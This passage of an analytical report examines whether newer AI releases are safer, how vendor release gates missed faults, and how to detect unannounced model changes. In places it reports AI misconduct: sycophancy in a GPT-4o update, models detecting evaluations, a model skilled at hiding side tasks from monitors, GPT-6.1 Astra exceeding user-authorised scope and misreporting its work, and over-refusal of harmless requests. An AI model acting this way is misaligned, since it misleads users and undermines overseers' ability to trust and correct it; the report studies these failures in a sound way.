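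Other losses show up only when a model gets many attempts. The researchers also measured the share of tasks for which 50 attempts would include a working program but no secure one. Between the first and second releases, this share rose by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen, 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot, all statistically significant. By the third release, it was no longer significantly above its first-release level for any of the three. Qwen's second release was specialised in programming but was the family's least secure flagship on six of the 16 weaknesses, so a specialised model is not necessarily safer in its own field.

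Individual weaknesses can return even when the overall result improves. GPT-4o never made one common memory error in its working programs, but OpenAI's newest models did. Some of these categories include only one or two tasks, so such examples are weak evidence about programming in general. The benchmark is also older than most of the models, and leaked tasks could make later releases look better than they are. Leaks could therefore explain some of the improvements, but they are less likely to explain the regressions.

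### Safer over the years, but not at every step

The best evidence for presuming that newer releases are safer comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026). The study gave 72 models, released between January 2024 and April 2026, control of a simulated robot in a hospital room and 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged that, on average, 54.4% of the responses broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

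Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower rate than every older one. Claude and GPT, the two families that got worse in the study by Ford and colleagues, improved steadily in this study, while the trend was weaker or uneven for Gemini and Qwen. Both results can be right because the studies cover different versions and different harms.

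If safety and release date roughly follow a joint bell curve, the correlation of −0.61 means that the newer of two randomly chosen models is safer about 72% of the time. Among proprietary models alone, the correlation was −0.40, which gives about 64%. Random pairs often come from different developers and may be two years apart, so for two consecutive releases of one product, the chance that the newer one is safer could well be closer to 50%.

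Those odds are too low to replace a test. In Littlewood and colleagues' nuclear example, reducing confidence that the new system is no worse from 90% to 64% would raise the worst-case expected failure rate before testing from 0.11 to 0.37.

Some of the improvement may also come from models refusing more. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote every harmful instruction as a harmless one and counted how often models refused those too. Across all 72 models, violation rates were not linked to refusals of harmless instructions, so the safer models were not simply refusing everything. But among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions (a correlation of −0.89), and Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of them. Developers seem to make models more likely to refuse in some versions and less likely in others.

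One AI model did all the grading in the robot study, and the researchers checked only 45 responses by hand. But studies with different graders also found that safety can get worse. The rises for Grok and GPT come from a panel of AI judges, those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from people, and those in insecure code from automated tests. Faulty grading is therefore unlikely to explain them all. How often such losses happen is much less certain, because most of these comparisons cover only two or three versions of each product.

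Newer models may be better at recognising tests, which could affect all of these results. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being evaluated would score better without being safer in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, concedes that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". An apparent improvement in safety therefore needs more scrutiny than an apparent decline, since a model has little reason to behave worse because it thinks it is being watched.

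### What Anthropic retested for Fable 5.1

Developers have to decide at each release which tests to repeat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with them on 1 September, shows one company's choices in detail. The two products have the same weights. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser filters for approved organisations.

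Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as a new language model and its most capable so far, although the version number looks like that of a small update to Fable 5. Anthropic repeated most of its tests and carried some conclusions over from earlier models.

| Risk | New evidence for 5.1 | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Expert reviews and three kinds of automated test | The assumption that the model could help, and the protections that go with it |
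| New biological and chemical weapons | Expert reviews and two automated tests | Wider biology safeguards from the previous model |
| Automated AI research | Internal measures and outside testing by the research group METR | The two reasons for judging Mythos 5 to be below the danger threshold |
| Harmful action by the model itself | Automated audit and monitoring of internal use | Most of the argument in a company-wide risk report from August 2026 |
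| Cyberattacks | Four capability tests and new tests of the filters | Most of Fable 5's rules on what to block |

The first row is the easiest to defend. Anthropic had already treated weaker models as if they could help a novice make a known weapon, so it kept the same kinds of protections for the stronger one without proving that it could. If the assumption is wrong, the result is some unnecessary caution. Carrying over a reassuring conclusion is riskier. For new types of weapon, Anthropic gathered fresh evidence before deciding that the model still fell short of the threshold. Biology experts who had tried both versions rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5 as an assistant.

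Some of these tests did not use the model that customers received. The system card says in one passage that Anthropic ran all the evaluations in the risk section on the final snapshot, but later says that several biology scores come from an earlier snapshot without safety training. Anthropic used the earlier snapshot because refusals would have hidden what the model could do, and calls it representative. This makes sense for measuring a dangerous ability, but the result carries over to the released model only if later training added little ability.

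Anthropic also updated one of the tests, a set of virology questions, to work with newer models' reasoning settings, and then ran two older models on the new version.

| Model | Old version of the test | New version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

The update reversed the order of the two older models. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, which is plausible. But a reader who compared Mythos 5.1's 0.58 with Mythos 5's original 0.56 would see a small gain, while the new test shows a small loss. Rerunning the older models was the right precaution. In September, OpenAI (2026) similarly updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to that model's system card.

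Mythos 5.1 did better than other Claude models on some safety measures and worse on others, so it cannot simply be called "at least as safe". It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. In the automated audit, it misbehaved less than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Opus 5. It ignored explicit constraints less often than previous models, but was more willing than recent ones to follow instructions to state minor falsehoods. Of the models Anthropic has tested, it was also among the best at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

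Some safety fixes are made in the system prompt rather than the model. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved 5.1's handling of harmful requests. In June, Anthropic had also reported that Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that changing the website's system prompt largely fixed this. API customers who write their own system prompts should therefore test such conversations separately.

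### Grounds for skipping a test

Developers sometimes carry a result over because two products share the same weights. Anthropic ran its alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, such as a habit of deceiving users, but weaker for requests that Fable's filters block or send to another model. The system card for 5.1 has a separate section on the effect of that rerouting.

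Another reason to carry over safety results is that the new model is no more capable than one already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, relies partly on this comparison with Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated very low. It also reports that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies, which is necessary because a weaker model can still be more willing to do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's alignment risk was very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, even though it did not advance the company's capability frontier.

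A conclusion about one model that relies on another's assessment can also lapse when that assessment changes. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its general estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The July judgement on Opus 5 had relied on the earlier rating for Fable 5, so Opus 5 presumably needed reassessing too, although neither model had changed.

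Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and a full risk report covering all public models every three to six months. It may assess similar models together in a risk report if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research than any model it has analysed.

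Anthropic decides whether a model meets these conditions. An earlier commitment worked similarly. When it launched Opus 4.5, the company promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6, explaining that dangerous research abilities had become harder to rule out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

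For public releases, the policy requires an extra risk analysis only when a model is significantly more capable, whereas the studies of successive versions mostly measured behaviour. A model could repeat GPT's 15-point rise in violations under pressure without a significant gain in capability, and the policy would not require the analysis. The rise might still appear in the system card, but only if the developer's own tests included similar situations.

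## Faulty updates that passed the vendor's own tests

Some faulty updates still pass the vendor's release gate, the set of tests an update must pass before it goes into use. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained how this happened in three accounts, which cover one update to ChatGPT and two periods when Claude performed badly. Only the vendors have the internal logs, so outsiders can check the symptoms in these accounts much better than the causes.

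### How a release gate works

A release often bundles many changes. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it tests adjustments to a model's training individually, then combines them into a single candidate. It runs the candidate through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks that involve no real users. These cover mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and OpenAI uses the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

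Experienced staff also talk to the candidate, looking for problems that a score would miss. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". Safety tests can block a launch. In spring 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured how often models made things up or deceived people, but mainly to track its overall progress, so a poor result would not normally have stopped a release. It also tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and has people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is known as red teaming.

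The vendor then tries a promising candidate on real users in a small A/B test, which compares the old and new versions by people's ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their use of the product. If the results are good, the vendor extends the update to everyone in stages, watches for trouble and, if necessary, rolls back to the previous version. Anthropic used similar checks in 2025: benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small "canary" group.

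### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic, which meant that it not only flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began a rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

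OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked helpful alone but did harm together. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

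Two changes can easily be harmless alone and harmful together. Suppose training gives each answer the reward

$$R = (1-w)\,Q + w\,A$$

where Q is the main quality signal, A is users' approval and w is the weight on approval. An honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer earns more as long as w is below 0.375. One change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 does no damage, and neither does a second change of the same size on its own. With both, w is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76, and training starts to favour flattery. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

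The interaction explains why the fault arose, but OpenAI tested the combined model before launch and still missed it, because none of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The offline scores looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

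The A/B test was a weak check on this update. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval even if its answers have not improved. The test would have been more informative with a measure that training had not used.

Some expert testers did notice that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, although they were more worried about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good numbers over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The choice was less obviously wrong at the time, because experts who try every candidate will often find something that feels odd, and a company that acted on every such doubt would also block good updates. A sensible middle course would have been to delay the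 launch long enough to turn the doubt into a test.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even if the only evidence is qualitative. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

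### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that serves Claude. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims to give users the same quality on all of them.

The first fault began on 5 August. The router sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The share rose after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread traffic between servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds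 were much less affected. The share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and was under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The routing was also "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to follow it. This made the fault look very different from one user to the next. If a router misdirects 16% of messages independently, about 97% of 20-message conversations contain at least one misdirected message. If it keeps every conversation on the server where it started, 16% of conversations are misdirected throughout and the rest are unaffected. In the second case, most people see nothing wrong and may doubt those who complain.

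The second fault, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some programs had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault, which also appeared in late August, affected how the system picked tokens. Before drawing the next token, the system lists the most probable ones. Anthropic produced this list with a fast approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least likely candidates. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most probable token. In the earlier example with two tokens, the other token, which normally comes up 27% of the time, would then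 come up every time.

A workaround that Anthropic's engineers added in December 2024 for a related symptom had been hiding this bug. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

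Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to separate their reports from the usual complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic fixed the router on 4 September. On 9 September, it used its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), to report two faults, the first of which had begun five weeks earlier, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find them. It finished rolling out the last corrections on 18 September.

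Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A programming agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message and try again, so it still passes a test of the finished program. The first fault was also very rare for most of August. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, a random sample of 100 requests had a 45% chance of including none of them. If the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 20 points, the average would have dropped by only 0.16 points, and detecting that drop reliably would have taken over half a million questions on each date. A test on a separate server would not have revealed a routing fault at any sample size. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

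Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Engineers had limited access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not simply look through the bad answers. Protecting privacy is worth some delay, but it makes a vendor more dependent on users who report problems.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who criticized Anthropic for an apparent lack of unit tests and thought it relied too heavily on evaluations. A unit test checks one small piece of code against a known answer. Hearn's criticism is fair for the third fault, since a program can easily check whether a fast method and an exact one agree on the most probable token. But a test of that step alone might still have passed, because the bug depended on the surrounding operations. Anthropic removed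 the source of the bug by switching to the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later, Claude Code also went through a period of lower quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the application around the model. The weights behind each model name stayed the same, and customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

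The first was a deliberate change to Claude Code's effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium and explained why in a message in the product. In its own tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

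The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn of that session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's usage allowances faster, because the servers could no longer reuse stored text from earlier turns.

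This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and employees' daily use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the symptoms in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

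The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in its chosen evaluations during several weeks of internal testing, and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Because the instruction and the model were released together, a user who noticed worse code that week could easily have blamed the model.

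Removing lines one at a time from the full prompt is a good way to find this kind of fault, because Anthropic reports that the instruction caused the problem in combination with other prompt changes. Testing the instruction alone might have found nothing. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised to release changes more slowly if they might trade intelligence for other benefits, and to have more of its staff use the public build of Claude Code.

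### Why the gates let these faults through

The seven faults had different causes and lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Fault | Days in use | What it affected | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | about 5 | ChatGPT users generally | No test measured it |
| Misrouted requests | at least 30 | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | Rare, and arose in live traffic |
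| Stray characters | up to 8 | Some answers from three models | No check for unexpected characters |
| Dropped top token | 10 to 18 | Some answers from up to three models | Came and went with surrounding code |
| Lower effort | 34 | Claude Code users who kept the default | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Lost reasoning | 15 | Sessions left idle for over an hour | Rare condition, hidden by other experiments |
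| Length limits | 4 | Claude Code users | Test set too narrow |

The GPT-4o fault reached almost everyone at once, and OpenAI recognised it within three days. The misrouting and the lost reasoning affected a minority and lasted for weeks. A vendor that releases an update in stages limits the damage but gets a weaker signal if something is wrong, because the product still works for most users. The lower effort setting is an exception. It affected a large group but lasted longer than the other Claude Code faults, probably because Anthropic regarded it as a choice rather than a fault.

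Faults that overlap are harder still to diagnose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes users' differing symptoms to three changes that each reached different people at different times. By Anthropic's dates, the first two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, when a user could have had both problems, one or neither. The third change, the length limits, came six days after the second fault ended, so a user who tracked quality over the whole period would have seen the product get worse, recover and get worse again.

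Faults that appear only under rare conditions need a different remedy from those missed by narrow test sets. An automated test that finishes in ten minutes never leaves a session idle for an hour, so repeating it would not have exposed the lost reasoning. Anthropic called this a corner case, but it was part of the programmer Willison's normal routine. Willison (2026) had 11 Claude Code sessions waiting at the time, including some of the kind that sit idle for a day or longer. A vendor can find such conditions by studying how people use the product, and then write tests that reproduce them.

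After each incident, the vendor added tests for the fault it had just found: sycophancy at OpenAI, and unexpected characters and prompt changes at Anthropic. These tests should catch a repeat, but they are less useful against the next fault, which may be of a different kind. For example, the improvements Anthropic promised in September 2025 mainly concerned the machines that serve the model, but the faults of March and April 2026 arose in the application between users and those machines.

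### The model that OpenAI held back

A vendor's pre-release checks can also stop a faulty update. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due in ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex in October. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

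*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model went beyond what users had asked without checking back for further directions. These failings make each other worse in an agent that works alone for hours, because the user relies on the agent's report to find out whether it has overstepped.

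Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI changed what could block a launch. In spring 2025 it tracked deception but did not normally let the result stop a release. By September 2026, its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before even employees could use it. Alignment here means how far a model's conduct matches what its developers intend. OpenAI had also raised its alignment thresholds that summer, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led it to pause some training for two weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore faced a check that measured the relevant behaviour, compared it with the previous version and could block the release whatever the model's other strengths.

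The press reports give no scores or thresholds, so outsiders cannot judge how far short the model fell. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it. The objection is strongest for close cases, where a company under commercial pressure could lower the threshold without anyone outside knowing.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that most user feedback was negative. The model solved extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what the user wanted and tended to do more than the task required. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar failing, though perhaps to a very different degree. A model that passes the vendor's tests has met the vendor's threshold, which may be lower than a particular customer's.

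### What user complaints prove

In both Claude cases, users noticed a loss of quality before the vendor's tests detected it, but they were less reliable about the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes speculation in August 2025 that Anthropic was limiting the model to save capacity or had secretly replaced it. Anthropic denied both and blamed the three bugs. In 2026 it again said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That statement is consistent with the lower default effort setting only if "models" means the weights, because Anthropic knew from its tests that the new default made Claude slightly less intelligent.

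These two cases can't tell us how often complaints are right. They are well known because the vendor looked into them and found faults, and there is no matching list of complaints that led nowhere. What matters for any one case is how much more likely the complaints are if there is a fault than if there is none:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{complaints})}{P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{complaints})} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{complaints} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{complaints} \mid \text{no fault})}$$

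Suppose one update in five has a serious fault, and a wave of complaints follows 90% of faulty updates and 60% of sound ones. The complaints then raise the chance of a fault only from 20% to 27%. A more specific symptom is much stronger evidence. If Thai characters appear in English answers after half of the faulty updates but only 1% of the sound ones, reports of them raise the chance from 20% to 93%. These numbers are also invented, but they show why Anthropic could dismiss the early reports as normal variation and why it later credited users who had sent specific, reproducible examples.

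According to the blog Rentier Digital, Stella Laurenzo, who runs AI infrastructure at the chip company AMD, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions from January to early April 2026. The median length of the model's visible reasoning fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March. The average number of files the agent read before each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. A check for stopping too early, which had never gone off before, went off about ten times a day after 8 March.

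This is much better evidence than a feeling that the product has got worse, and the timing fits the switch to a lower effort setting on 4 March, but it does not rule out other causes. Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February, so the January sessions used an earlier model, and the tasks may have changed too. Anthropic was also changing how the product displayed reasoning, which may have affected the text in the records. The lost-reasoning bug began on 26 March, too late to explain most of a change in March.

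Sometimes an investigation finds no single fault. In October 2025 OpenAI looked into complaints that Codex was getting worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the rest of the Codex team (2025) reported that they had found no large problem that would explain a steady decline, but had found several smaller ones and gradual shifts in behaviour. New features, including compaction, which condenses long conversations, had encouraged some of these shifts. The complaints were partly right, but restoring "the old model" would not have been the right remedy for these causes.

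The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are harder to assess. Users praised the model at launch, but within days there were reports that it had become less intelligent. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, relays claims that Chinese-speaking users were worst affected and that OpenAI was sending many of them to weaker models. It suggests a shortage of computing power as a cause but offers no evidence from OpenAI's systems. The article also notes that such complaints appear a few days after almost every major launch. By the calculation above, that makes them weak evidence that the model got worse. People drawn in by a launch try impressive examples first and ordinary work later, so they can become more disappointed even if the model hasn't changed.

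On 15 September OpenAI released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex app, and some users said it partly helped. If they were right, at least some of the problem was in the app, but people also tend to see an improvement when they expect one. The article recommends a web page that claims to identify the model from its answers to three random challenges. Models show characteristic patterns when asked for "random" numbers, so the idea is sound in principle, and researchers use related methods to monitor endpoints from outside. But the article gives no error rate for the page. If the page often mistakes an unchanged GPT-6 Astra for a weaker model, thousands of worried users running it will produce hundreds of false alarms that look like proof.

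## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

A web page that tries to identify a model from three answers has a sensible idea but very little data. A customer who wants to know whether a vendor has changed an endpoint needs a test with a known rate of false alarms. Researchers have built several since 2024, and all of them make the same comparison. The tester collects a sample of outputs now, takes a sample from an earlier date, and asks whether both could have come from the same probability distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. If P(y|x) is the earlier probability of answer y to prompt x and Q(y|x) the current one, the null hypothesis is

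$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the test}$$

The comparison usually doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so the tester often doesn't need an answer key or a grader. The tester can also take the earlier sample from a trusted copy of the model, such as an open model's published weights. The test then checks whether the endpoint serves what the provider advertises, rather than whether it has changed since last month.

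### Rerunning a benchmark

The most familiar method is to ask the endpoint the same questions at intervals and compare the scores, much as the 2023 study of ChatGPT compared two versions. This needs only ordinary access, but it is expensive. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five language models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, or about $1,800 a year.

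The method costs less if it uses only questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. In September 2026 a blogger started testing Claude Opus 5.5 every day to see whether it got worse after launch, as users often suspect of new models. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes asking the model 2,336 questions four times each. On about 97% of them, the model was right all four times or wrong all four times, so those questions could reveal little about a small change. The daily test uses 78 questions that the model sometimes missed.

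Accuracy on this panel was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The standard error of each comparison was 1.8 points, so chance could easily produce either difference. By a standard power calculation, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of about five points. A change of that size on the panel, which contains the least stable 3% of questions, would barely move the score on the full set. The panel is less suited to detecting a change that affects only questions the model used to get right every time.

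### Comparing whole answers

A score discards most of what an answer contains, so a near miss and gibberish can count as equally wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the texts themselves. In its main experiments, the tester asks each source to continue 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages, about ten times per passage, with each continuation limited to 50 tokens.

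The next step is to measure how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token (or the same character, if the endpoint returns only text). They average this count over pairs of earlier answers, pairs of current answers, and mixed pairs. With k for the similarity, y and y′ for earlier answers and z and z′ for current ones, the distance between the two samples is

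$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2\,E[k(y,z)]$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between a sample of earlier answers and a sample of current ones. Suppose two earlier answers match in 30 positions on average, two current answers also match in 30, and a mixed pair matches in only 22. The distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. If nothing had changed, mixed pairs would be as similar as the others and the distance would be close to zero. To get a p-value, the tester runs a permutation test, which shuffles the answers between the two samples.

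The median chance of detecting a quantised or watermarked copy of a model was 77.4% with ten answers per prompt. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own output. The test was weak at telling 32-bit from 16-bit weights, a difference few customers would notice. It detected most replacements of one model by another every time, but swaps between close relatives in the Llama family only about three times in four. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples and detected the change more than half the time from its continuations of Wikipedia passages, so a tester does not have to guess which subject an update affected.

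In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at both precisions, and an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. The most expensive audit of one endpoint on one task cost $0.93. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

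Eleven failures out of 31 is a high rate, but it measures departures from the published weights at one time, not how often those endpoints changed. A tester who can run an open model locally can instead use a rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025). The tester draws one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the endpoint's answer among them. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly over many prompts. The test needs the local copy's internal probabilities, so it cannot be used for a closed model.

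### Tracking log probabilities

Some endpoints return log probabilities with their answers. The log probabilities are far more informative, because each answer is only one draw from the distribution they describe. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a detection method that needs one token of input and one of output.

The tester sends the letter "x" and requests a single token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Endpoints return between 5 and 20 of these. After N requests in each period, the tester averages each token's log probability. If a token is missing from one response, the tester gives it the lowest value in that response, since its true value cannot be higher. The test statistic is the average gap between the two periods' means over all n tokens seen:

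$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.2, −2.0 and −3.5 in March and −0.3, −1.7 and −3.7 in June. The gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.2. Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, as the GPT-4.1 measurements showed, so the tester again needs a permutation test, this time on the pooled 2N responses.

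To compare this with other methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model, with changes ranging from drastic to barely perceptible. Some copies are fine-tuned on 1 to 512 real conversations. Others have random noise added to their weights, or have had from about one in a thousand to all of their weights removed. The researchers altered five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 copies.

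They compared their method with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with the test by Gao and colleagues. They ran each method 1,000 times on two samples from the original model, and 1,000 times on a sample from the original and a sample from each altered copy. They scored the methods by AUROC, which here is the probability that a method gives a higher statistic to a changed model than to an unchanged one.

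| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Whole-answer comparison | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

The costs are for GPT-4.1 at the paper's assumed prices, with each prompt sent once an hour. The test compares two samples of ten responses, so collecting a new sample takes ten hours. Collecting ten new responses every hour would cost ten times as much for each method, which is still under $2 a year for log probabilities.

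The price difference is certain. Log probabilities' accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is less certain overall, because the intervals overlap, but it is clear for small changes. At an AUROC threshold of 0.9, whole-answer comparison reliably detected the removal of half a model's weights, the algebra questions detected the removal of a sixteenth, and log probabilities detected the removal of about a thousandth. All three methods were less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. One step of LoRA on a small Qwen model changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

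Whole-answer comparison looks worse here than in its own paper mainly because TinyChange contains many tiny changes. A customer who only wants to know whether the vendor has swapped in a different model could use any of the three methods.

### 189 endpoints, 37 suspected changes

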